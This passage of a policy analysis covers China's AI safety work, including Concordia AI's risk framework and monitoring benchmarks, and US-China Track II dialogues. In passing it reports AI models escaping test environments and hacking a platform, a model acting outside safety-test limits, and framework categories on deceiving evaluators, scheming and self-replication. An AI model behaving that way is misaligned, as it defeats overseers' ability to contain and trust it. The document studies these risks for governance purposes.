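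The rise from six to 15 is large, but it has at least two causes besides growing concern about safety. AI research was expanding everywhere in those months, and the report does not compare China's count with another country's. The count also includes only work on large models, so a professor who had spent years studying how to fool small image classifiers would enter it after trying the same attack on a chatbot, even if their interests had not changed. The same rule can also lower the count. According to the report, interpretability looked weak in China partly because much of that work used smaller models, which were excluded.

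Concordia AI also identified the groups leading the research. It counted the last two or three names on each paper as "anchor authors", since senior researchers usually come last, and listed every group with at least one member who was an anchor author on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in 2023, because Concordia AI had set a much higher bar. It dropped five groups, merged two at Tsinghua that had the same leader, and added four. Most of the 11 are at universities, but the list also includes Shanghai AI Laboratory. "Chinese" is a loose label here, since the list also includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and a ByteDance team whose relevant safety work came from researchers in the United States.

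As a proxy for quality, the authors checked whether the anchor authors had won or been nominated for best-paper awards at leading conferences, or appeared in a Stanford list of the most-cited scientists. In eight of the 11 groups, at least one had. The authors called these measures incomplete and out of date, and told readers to judge the papers directly. The measures also cover a whole career, so someone can earn a place on a citation list without having written anything about safety. The honours are reasonable evidence that able people were entering the field, but weak evidence that the safety papers were good.

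Some of the papers are close to Western work. A ByteDance team studied unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a model after training, and the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, listed the team's paper among the best of 2023. Researchers at Tianjin University wrote tests for power seeking and self-awareness. Others are more specific to China. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests for Chinese values such as harmony as well as for harmlessness, so a Western laboratory could not adopt it unchanged.

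The 2024 paper counted eight unofficial dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which focused on frontier AI safety. Concordia AI later reported 12 Track II dialogues on AI safety, which suggests fast growth. However, the two counts may use different definitions, so the increase from two to 12 may not reflect a sixfold rise.

The reports reach people who influence policy. After the first edition, Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations, including the Brookings Institution, Google DeepMind, the Tony Blair Institute and the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by the leading American AI companies. Few people at these organisations read Chinese technical papers, so Concordia AI's choices about what to count can shape what they believe about China. People disagree about whether the resulting picture is accurate.

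### Forums and international reports

Concordia AI holds most of its public meetings at the World AI Conference, which has over 100 forums. Concordia AI's staff counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, up from 15 the year before, including one of their own in 2025.

In July 2026, the first year that President Xi attended the conference, the organisation held its Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum there. Besides Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan, the speakers included Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office for part of the Biden administration, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations' envoy on technology. Few other events have both the head of a Chinese state laboratory and a former White House official as speakers. Concordia AI lists their themes as open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement,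 in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The Safe AI Forum's scientists discuss much the same subjects in private and then negotiate a text, whereas Concordia AI's speakers address an audience and the organisation publishes the main points afterwards.

Concordia AI also holds private meetings. During the 2025 conference it co-hosted a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI with the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and two institutes each from Oxford and Tsinghua. Attendees from five regions represented companies, universities, think tanks and international organisations. They met under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on 14 months later deals with much the same problem. This does not prove that the workshop influenced the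 agreement, but specialists from both countries had already worked through the questions together.

Ng contributes to the main international review of AI safety science. She was a writer on the first International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI. Thirty countries, the United Nations and the European Union supported that report, and 75 experts oversaw it. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), also lists her as a contributor, alongside people from the Alan Turing Institute, Demos and Apollo Research. She can check the reports' claims about Chinese research or policy against the original sources.

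### The risk management framework

Western developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a Chinese counterpart, the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. It is a voluntary guideline for any developer.

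The framework takes developers through the whole process, from identifying risks and setting thresholds to testing models, reducing the risks and assigning responsibility. It covers seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI systems that carry out AI research without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

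Four of the five red lines from the Beijing dialogue fall within these areas. The fifth, power seeking, has no area of its own. The areas also include persuasion and collusion, which are not among the red lines.

Each area has a red line, which marks an intolerable level of risk, and a yellow line, which gives early warning. If a model is below the yellow line, in the green zone, the developer can release it and keep monitoring it. If it is between the two lines, the developer should add safeguards and control the release. If it is past the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The yellow lines serve the same purpose as the early-warning thresholds that the scientists in Venice had proposed ten months earlier.

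The yellow and red lines are based on Zhou Bowen's "45-degree law", which holds that an AI system's safety should improve as fast as its capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would follow the diagonal. This is hard to measure because neither safety nor capability has an agreed unit. The lines are a practical substitute, since a developer only has to show which side of a line a model falls on.

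In 2025, Concordia AI's technical staff contributed to a companion report that applied the framework to 18 leading models. The testers put every model in the green or yellow zone and found that none had crossed a red line. Leading models have become much more capable since then.

### The risk monitoring platform

The framework is a guide for developers judging their own models, whereas Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares models from many developers. Concordia AI launched the platform with a report on the third quarter of 2025. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, its summary of that report, describes the platform as the first of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The platform tracked 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia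 AI argued that it was needed because developers' own assessments lack common standards and independent checks, and one-off tests by outsiders cannot show a trend.

The staff run existing public benchmarks, most of them by Western researchers, and give each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score. Capability tests ask whether the model could help with something dangerous. Safety tests ask whether it refuses harmful requests, resists attempts to get round its safeguards and tells the truth. These were the main results:

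| Test | What it measures | Result in the first report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge useful for cyberattacks | Top score rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year |
| CyberSecEval2-VulnerabilityExploit | Exploiting flaws in software | Top score rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| CyBench | Breaking into practice systems to find a hidden string | Top score rose from 25.0 to 40.0 |
| BioLP-Bench | Finding faults in biology protocols | Four models beat human experts |
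| LAB-Bench CloningScenarios | Planning cloning experiments | Two models beat human experts |
| LAB-Bench SeqQA | Understanding DNA and protein sequences | Best model 71.5, human experts 79 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusing harmful biology requests | 40% of models refused over 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Bio | Refusing harmful biology requests | 15% of models refused over 80% of them |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusing harmful chemistry requests | 30% of models refused over 80% of them |
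| StrongReject | Resisting 31 ways of bypassing safeguards | 40% of models scored above 80 |
| MASK | Honesty | Four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50 |

Each model also gets a Risk Index in each area. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had low indices in every area, although they were among the most capable, so good safeguards evidently lower the index. The index therefore estimates the danger from a model as released, with its safeguards on.

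Concordia AI also identifies the models on what it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model is on this frontier if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety, while model B scores 70 and 60. B is off the frontier because A is more capable and less safe. A model C with scores of 60 and 30 would be on it, because A is more capable but also safer. Most of the models on the frontier in 2025 were reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They were far more capable than other models and about as safe.

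Concordia AI found that risk had risen in a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biology, 17 percent for chemistry and 50 percent for loss of control. These figures track the cumulative maximum, the highest index that any model has reached so far, which can never fall. It can rise even if most developers make their models safer, and something like this partly happened. The indices of the Chinese models DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax rose early and then fell in three of the four areas, while xAI's Grok became much riskier on loss of control and Tencent's Hunyuan on biology. The maximum is the right figure for judging the most dangerous model available, but it doesn't describe the industry as a whole.

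Although Concordia AI is based in Beijing, only two American model families, Claude and GPT, consistently scored above 80 in its ranking for resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

In a report published on 29 May, Concordia AI said that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter of 2026, while safety on loss of control had stagnated. That is plausible, because a developer can train a model to refuse questions about pathogens, whereas honesty has to hold across all topics. On 19 July Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference, and on 12 August it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

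Concordia AI launched a new version of its tests between the two results, so some of the increase may come from changes in how it measures risk. A rise of that size in under three months would be alarming if the tests had stayed the same. The models did improve quickly in those months, so the rise is probably not all due to the new tests. To separate the two effects, Concordia AI would have to run the old models through the new version or the new models through the old one.

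### Limits of the platform's method

The scores depend heavily on which benchmark the testers choose. SciKnowEval and SOSBench-Bio both measure whether a model refuses harmful biology requests, yet 40 percent of models scored above 80 percent on one and only 15 percent did on the other, so a developer could honestly cite either result. Combining several tests into one index reduces the effect of any single choice, but the index then depends on how the tests are weighted, which the headline number doesn't show.

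Knowledge tests are also weak evidence of what a model can do in practice. By late 2025 the best models scored 88 on cyberattack knowledge and 40 on practice break-ins. The break-in score is more relevant to a power company, but even those exercises have known solutions. In biology, it is worrying that models can beat experts at finding faults in a written protocol, but making a pathogen also requires materials, equipment and practical skill.

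Another limitation is elicitation, or getting a model to show its full capabilities. Standard benchmarks put the same questions to every model, so the results are comparable, but the testers don't push each model as hard as they could. An attacker who spent several months on one model would probably get more out of it. Western institutes and developers spend much of their effort on elicitation, and a platform that covers 15 developers several times a year can hardly do the same for each model.

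The Safety Score is less reliable for a Qwen model that anyone can modify than for a Claude model that runs on Anthropic's servers. The platform's first report found that open-weight and proprietary models were broadly similar in capability and safety, except that the most capable models were mostly proprietary and open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. But the similarity in safety depends on safeguards that users can remove from open-weight models. A user who has downloaded a model can retrain it until it stops refusing requests, and the developer can't prevent this.

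Loss of control is the hardest area to measure, and MASK covers only part of it. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or actions. That reasoning is sensible, and a low MASK score is a reason for concern. But a high score gives little reassurance, because a model can be honest in a test and behave differently when it works on its own for days.

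The platform is still useful, mostly for comparing developers, because it applies the same tests to American and Chinese models. Its results can help identify which developers have weak safeguards and whether they are improving. The developer's own tests and those of a government institute with early access should count for more when judging whether a given model is safe to release.

### The visit to the United States in October 2026

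Concordia AI had briefed foreign companies since at least its first report, but a trip in autumn 2026 attracted more attention. *Politico* reported it on 18 November, and Maxwell (2026) summarised the story the same day in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* for SFist, a San Francisco news site. In October a delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. The delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington, spoke at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and appeared at events around the United Nations General Assembly. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted.

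Tse and Ng said the talks were about Chinese AI research, safety concerns and the possibility of an international effort to slow the development of ever more powerful systems. Discussing whether both countries might slow down is close to diplomacy, and goes further than the newsletter, which explains Chinese regulations to engineers.

A meeting between a Beijing organisation and OpenAI's technical staff was bound to look suspicious to some people in Washington at the time, whatever its agenda. By the day the story appeared, the United States and nine allies had signed a declaration on securing the AI supply chain against China. The Treasury, whose secretary leads the American side of the official AI dialogue, was discussing with the White House whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Two Republican members of Congress had reportedly opened an investigation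 into such use.

According to Ng, the American researchers mainly wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies and scientists took the risks, and whether China would consider slowing its development of advanced AI if the United States agreed to do the same. Concordia AI is well placed to answer the first question because it has collected evidence on it for three years. It can also report what Chinese experts and officials say publicly about a slowdown, but only the Chinese government could say whether it would consider one. Maxwell does not report what Ng told the researchers.

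## Whether unofficial talks change what governments do

Concordia AI's staff can brief OpenAI, and scientists can sign statements on red lines, but only governments can impose rules on developers or make agreements with each other. Supporters of unofficial talks accept this but argue, for three main reasons, that experts can make it easier for officials to act later.

Unofficial talks can help experts learn what the other side means by its terms. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined talks with Chinese experts around 2020. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), he recalled that the two sides were "talking past each other" about autonomous weapons until both put their definitions in writing.

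Experts can also keep meeting when officials stop. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), made this point in the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), saying that academics should go ahead and prepare if governments aren't ready to discuss a subject directly.

Lastly, experts can prepare ideas and wording that officials later adopt. R. David Edelman, a former American official, argues this in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). He says officials have no time for 100-hour dialogues or 50-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore the options. Because the outsiders represent nobody, a government can adopt or reject their ideas with "total deniability". Edelman says unofficial experts may have better ideas than diplomats, but he does not claim they have better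 access.

It is hard to test whether unofficial talks influence governments, because a government text that resembles an earlier unofficial one is only weak evidence of influence. Both texts may reflect the same events, or officials may have had the idea first and passed it to the experts in the talks.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

After Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019, which included a session on AI, Brookings asked Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who leads Tsinghua's CISS, whether the two institutions could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. They held the first round that October and had held 11 by January 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) puts the total at 14 by June 2026. The teams met in third countries, and online during the pandemic. According to Brookings' *Laying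 the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute funded the dialogue.

Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, told the 2025 webinar that the organisers feared an arms race. If each country saw the other building military AI and did not know why, both might build faster and end up in a conflict that neither wanted. He also thought rules on nuclear weapons had started between the two superpowers and then spread, and hoped rules on AI could do the same.

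The teams met in private and published nothing for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how military AI systems fail. Meserole considers the memos among the most useful things the teams did. If American planners think Chinese engineers don't understand these failures, they will expect China to deploy unsafe systems early, and may feel they have to cut corners to keep up. Chinese planners could reason the same way. A memo showing that the other side understands the failures weakens this reasoning.

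Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, designed war games for the teams. She made the countries in her scenarios unidentifiable so that players could discuss an accident without defending their own side. When they met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team. In one kind of game, an AI-enabled weapon made a mistake during a conventional war, and the players had to work out how to avoid escalation. The two sides took turns writing scenarios, and Schneider said their choices showed which dangers each side feared most.

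The teams also compiled a glossary. In Munich in February 2024, they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had already published, and did not try to write joint ones. They released the glossary in August 2024.

This is good evidence that the participants came to understand each other better, but not that officials did. Xiao said the dialogue had met its original aims of building understanding and trust among the experts, but that tension between the two countries had limited its progress.

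### What happened in Geneva in May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. A participant in unofficial talks, whom DefenseScoop did not name, said AI "probably" would not have been among the summit's results without Track II dialogues, because officials on both sides first had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject. The dialogues could plausibly have had this effect because former officials who attend them brief their old colleagues, sometimes "over a beer". The American team had met Pentagon officials before its May 2024 round in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards.

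But the source is anonymous and had an interest in the dialogues looking useful. DefenseScoop also does not identify the organisers of the Thailand meeting, so it isn't clear that the claim is about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The two presidents also had other reasons to discuss AI that month. The United States and China had just signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the British government's summit at Bletchley Park.

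MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, write that the Brookings–Tsinghua talks "helped lay the groundwork" for the Geneva meeting, which they describe as being about military uses of AI. The delegations do not fit that description well. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments, and Chinese officials from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, the internet regulator, the economic planning commission, and the ministries for science and for industry. It lists no defence officials from either country, whereas the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had spent almost five years on military AI.

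The meeting went badly. According to PBS News' *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans publicly said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", while China's foreign ministry said it had taken a "stern stance" on American restrictions. The newsletter Geopolitechs, which translated the Chinese account, found "very limited consensus" and no material outcome.

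The talks seem to have gone worse in private. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Chris McGuire, who led AI policy towards China on Biden's National Security Council, similarly writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that the United States sent technical experts while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. His description of the Chinese delegation may be a little unfair, since the White House list includes the ministries that regulate AI, though those ministries may have sent people with little technical knowledge.

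Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gives a more favorable account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in its dialogue, called the official talks in Geneva "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He blames the two governments for arriving with different expectations about the agenda. This is awkward for supporters of Track II, because the dialogue was partly meant to prepare officials for this kind of meeting. Weeks earlier, Hass and Colin Kahl, the head of the American team, had published a list of suitable topics, including protecting power grids and hospitals from AI-enabled cyberattacks. The unofficial talks may have helped bring the officials to Geneva,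 but they did not help them agree on what to discuss.

The experts' discussions could at least have given the Americans some warning of what to expect. In the 2025 webinar, Hass said his Chinese colleagues tended to be more sceptical about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. One of them, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, said he did not think current methods would lead to it. People who doubt that such systems are coming will naturally see little practical point in discussing how humans might lose control of them. It isn't known whether anyone told the American delegation about this scepticism.

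### The nuclear agreement of November 2024

The supporters' best example comes from Lima, where Biden and Xi met on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). NHPR (2024) reported that China had never made this statement before. Hass and Kahl had already written in April that the Brookings and Tsinghua teams shared the same view. After Lima, Kahl said the participants were proud that the two presidents had endorsed the principle.

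The sequence looks less impressive beside what the American government was doing at the time:

- 2022. In its Nuclear Posture Review, the United States commits itself to keeping "a human in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's nuclear decisions.
- February 2023. The United States includes the principle in a declaration on military AI that it wants other countries to join.
- 2023. Sullivan announces in a speech that the White House will seek a global accord on the subject, as reported in Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*.
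- November 2023. American officials drop the principle from the declaration because some countries will not accept it. At Woodside, Biden and Xi do not reach an agreement on it or set up formal talks, and Sullivan is left to pursue it with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.
- April 2024. Hass and Kahl publish the experts' shared view.
- November 2024. Biden and Xi agree on the sentence in Lima.

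Most of these details come from Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, an analysis written after Woodside. Sullivan writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, which matches this timeline. He says China was suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so Beijing had to differ visibly from Moscow. In the same article, he calls Track II talks valuable but doesn't connect them with the sentence. The White House readout credits the official AI dialogue and the two countries' support for each other's resolutions at the United Nations.

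So the idea did not originate with the experts' published agreement. The experts may even have got it from the US government, since Kahl had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy earlier in the Biden administration and brought his knowledge of the American position to the dialogue.

The dialogue could still have helped on the Chinese side. Lawfare suggests that Beijing may have valued the principle less because its rival proposed it, a bias that psychologists call reactive devaluation. Chinese officials might take the same idea more seriously if they heard it from Fu Ying's centre. This is the best argument for the dialogue's influence, and it is plausible, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it.

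Even if unofficial talks did influence governments, the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was not the only one that could have done so. Between 2022 and 2024, two other organisations ran meetings on AI in nuclear command for experts from the five recognised nuclear powers, including China. They held four in-person roundtables and consulted the five countries' disarmament ambassadors, according to Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024).

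Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, told the webinar that the nuclear agreement came from the glossary. That seems unlikely, because the agreement is a single sentence and its one contested term is "human control". According to Dong Ting of CISS, the glossary group had discussed "meaningful human control" mainly to understand why the two sides saw it differently, rather than just to find a shared definition.

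It is also unclear how much the Biden-Xi sentence on AI and nuclear weapons changed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that it was not a formal agreement. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), neither country was about to give AI that control anyway. Sullivan values the sentence mostly as proof that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

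### How China got its counterpart to the AI safety institutes

CnAISDA, the network that acts as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes, is a different kind of evidence because three of the people who helped build it also took part in the unofficial talks. Andrew Yao convened the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed several of their statements. In a history of the association, Singer and colleagues call all three "policy entrepreneurs", meaning people outside the government who use their contacts to get an idea adopted.

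After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley Park in November 2023, some of China's leading AI thinkers wanted one too. There was little sign that China would create one until the Beijing Academy of AI's yearly conference in June 2024. On a panel there, remarks by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who had signed the Oxford statement, prompted several Chinese panellists to speak warmly of a Chinese institute. In July the Communist Party's leaders made AI safety supervision one of their goals for the next five years. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seem to have competed for the role, and a few set up websites that presented them as the Chinese institute. In February 2025, CnAISDA launched in Paris at an event run by Xue's institute at Tsinghua and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.

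Foreigners and Chinese experts discussed the idea on the conference panel before it became official. The wording of CnAISDA's first public document is a stronger clue that unofficial talks had an influence. At the Paris launch, the association called for the world to be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". Translated literally, the Chinese version refers to the means to stem the "distribution and operation" of such models. Eleven months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had asked for "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The association also wanted "early warning thresholds" for catastrophic risks, which the scientists had proposed in Venice.

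The match on dangerous models is too close to be a coincidence. Somebody who helped write the Paris document probably had the Beijing statement at hand. The match is evidence that the dialogues supplied language to a body with government backing. But the overlap in people makes the match less surprising, since Yao and his colleagues could have reused wording they had already signed. It also doesn't show that the government adopted the ideas, because the document contains only the association's proposals.

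The government's reasons for backing CnAISDA may have had little to do with the scientists' worries. Singer and colleagues think it mainly wanted to be included in global discussions of AI, and the foreign institutes gave it an obvious model to follow. The scientists' influence also predates the dialogues. Fu had led work on a set of AI principles by 2019, and Xue chaired the committee that issued China's ethical norms for AI in 2021. The organisers probably invited them because they already had influence with the government.

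In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, but they did see signs that the scientists behind it were influencing China's leaders. At a meeting on AI that April, the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, had referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for risk warning and emergency response. The scientists may have contributed to that, but so may DeepSeek's success that January, which gave China's leaders reason to worry about the risks of a leading Chinese model.

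### Loss of control in Chinese official documents

Some ideas from the dialogues now appear in Chinese government guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026 that the framework covers AI systems that improve themselves, deceive the people evaluating them or break out of test environments, and that it asks developers to check safety during training.

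Self-improvement and deception of evaluators are close to two of the five red lines that the scientists drew in Beijing in 2024. They did not list escape from a test environment separately, though a system that escaped might copy itself or attack other computers.

The case for influence is weaker here than for CnAISDA, because the resemblance is in the topics, not in distinctive wording. Researchers and companies around the world had been writing about self-improvement and deception for years. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and later a model from the Chinese company Moonshot acted outside the limits of a safety test, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*. China's internet regulator warned about such escapes on 1 September. If TC260's drafters were still working that summer, they could also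 have taken the problem from the news.

Official concern about human control predates the International Dialogues, the first of which took place in 2023. The norms that Xue's committee issued in 2021 already included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". The dialogues can't have been the source of that phrase, but they may have helped make its meaning more specific.

Official meetings have also spread such ideas. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with risk thresholds. Singer and colleagues describe the later commitments by 17 Chinese companies as China's own version. Chinese officials and companies therefore had sources for these ideas outside Track II.

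Adopting the words doesn't settle how officials will use them either. Zhao points out that the framework is guidance and gives independent evaluators no legal right to follow a model's training. Kimmel adds that people can use the same terms with different aims. When Xi asked for "secure and controllable" AI in July 2026, he might have meant protecting users or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats.

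### Why former negotiators doubt it

McGuire thinks the main obstacle is what the Chinese government wants, which better ideas won't change. In his view, it worries most about falling further behind the United States and treats safety talks as a way to get access to American technology. He also argues that China has long resisted arms control and never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which pushed Washington and Moscow into their first nuclear agreements. He would therefore keep any dialogue narrowly focused on safety and tighten chip controls until the Chinese government sees a deal as in its own interest.

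Sullivan agrees that Chinese officials are suspicious, telling the Los Angeles Times that they see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". But he points to the Lima sentence as proof that patient work can overcome this suspicion. McGuire replies that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", the only military area in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The unwritten agreement on major military actions that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would weaken McGuire's argument if both countries keep to it.

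Kimmel's poll gives the sceptics some support. The veterans of official talks gave only two of his 12 topics better than even odds of progress, and they were more pessimistic than the Track II participants on nearly all 12.

The results offer supporters of Track II some encouragement. The topics that ranked highest on feasibility and value combined included AI-enabled chemical, biological and nuclear threats, safeguards against biological misuse of models, and risks from non-state actors, all of which Track II participants had been discussing for years. In the Thailand talks, for instance, the Americans planned to take up generative AI and biological weapons next. But the former negotiators' pessimism matters more than the ranking, because they have tried to reach agreements with Chinese officials. Their low scores suggest that an idea can be sensible and popular among experts on both sides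 and still fail in official negotiations. Kimmel did not ask whether unofficial talks change governments' positions, so his poll does not settle that question.

The sceptics can also point to agreements that did not last. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. Kimmel calls the pledge "short-lived and unenforceable", partly because it depended on intent, which neither side trusted the other to judge. Crises have also interrupted contact, as happened after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The Geneva talks on AI never had a second round under Biden.

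Supporters answer that this is why unofficial channels are needed. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue continued through the pandemic, two changes of American president and the long gap after Geneva. Hass says its progress was "very jagged", with sudden gains after meetings that achieved nothing, and he expects the official talks to go the same way. The record supports the claim that unofficial contact lasts longer, but it is less clear that lasting contact changes much. Two years of continued meetings did not bring the officials back, and the Los Angeles Times reports that alarm over Anthropic's powerful Mythos model prompted the discussions about reviving the talks in 2026. Politics also affected the Track II meetings, which Xiao said became harder with each new round of sanctions.

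Another objection is that the people taking part don't make the decisions. During the 2025 webinar, a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI differed. After a silence, Schneider said that nobody there could speak for either military, and that China had still not published policies comparable to the American ones. People also disagree about whether the Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues represent wider Chinese opinion.

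Edelman considers this lack of authority an advantage, since people who can't commit their governments can explore ideas freely. Some participants are also close to government decision-makers. Shanahan's colleagues briefed the Pentagon, Xue advises China's State Council, and Fu spent a career in the foreign ministry. Sullivan's position is probably the most reasonable. He thinks Track II talks are useful and should continue, but that there is "no substitute" for governments talking directly.

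### What would count as evidence

Because the deniability that Edelman praises lets officials use an idea without saying where they got it, the public record will rarely credit the experts even when they deserve it. The omission of Track II from the White House readout is therefore only weak evidence against the dialogue's influence, though supporters can't treat it as evidence in their favour either.

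Better evidence would be dated documents showing what the experts proposed, that officials received the proposal before they settled their position, and that official drafts changed afterwards. For the nuclear sentence, the relevant documents are the notes of Sullivan's exchanges with Wang Yi and any memos that CISS sent to the Chinese government. For CnAISDA, they are the proposals that competing groups submitted and the reasons officials gave for choosing one. For the TC260 framework, a list of drafters and the successive drafts would show who added the passages on deception and when.

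Testimony would also help, especially from officials with no reason to overstate a dialogue's influence. An account by a Chinese negotiator would be particularly useful, since nearly all the claims of influence so far come from participants in the talks. Organisers could make later research easier by recording whom they brief and when, and releasing the records after some years.

The new official dialogue may show more clearly than any earlier case whether unofficial talks influence governments. Its proposed agenda includes rules for reporting AI incidents, which people linked to the Safe AI Forum and Concordia AI have already worked on. General agreement that countries should report serious incidents would prove little, because anyone could have thought of it. If the governments adopted an unusual classification scheme or an exact deadline that first appeared in one of the unofficial papers,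 that would be much harder to explain without the experts' influence.

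## The charge in the West that the intermediaries serve Beijing

Western critics of contact with Chinese AI safety experts make three charges against the intermediaries, often without distinguishing between them. The first is that the intermediaries act for the Chinese government and the Communist Party that controls it. The second is that they make China look more worried about AI than it is, which leads Western governments to become less cautious. The third is that they promote the ideas of wealthy Western donors who fear an AI catastrophe. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers.

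Each charge needs its own evidence. A group could exaggerate China's concern about AI safety without ever hearing from a Chinese official, for example because its staff badly want the two countries to cooperate. A donor who wants to slow AI everywhere wants to slow it in China too, so money from such a donor does not by itself show that a group serves Beijing.

### The Senate panel of April 2026

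The charges got the most attention when Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont hosted a panel at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 about the "existential threat" from AI. He invited the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the Montreal AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese professors, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who joined online from China. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), all four agreed that prominent warnings about human extinction were not overstated. Zeng said his institute's benchmark lists 94 classes of AI safety threats. Xue called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and said the two countries shared an interest in safety research.

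Most of the criticism came before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on X that Sanders was "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", and compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, the late Venezuelan president, for economic advice. Fox News' *Bernie Sanders' plans to schmooze with top Beijing AI experts ignites backlash* (2026) quoted Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, who respected Sanders's worries about AI but objected to discussing them in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party". Representative Pat Harrigan complained that China had just blocked Meta from buying the AI startup Manus, while Sanders was offering China a say in how America handles the same technology.

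Stoll went further in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, calling the professors Sanders's "Chinese allies". She also quoted Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence company Palantir, who said China was "desperate to use the left" to set America back.

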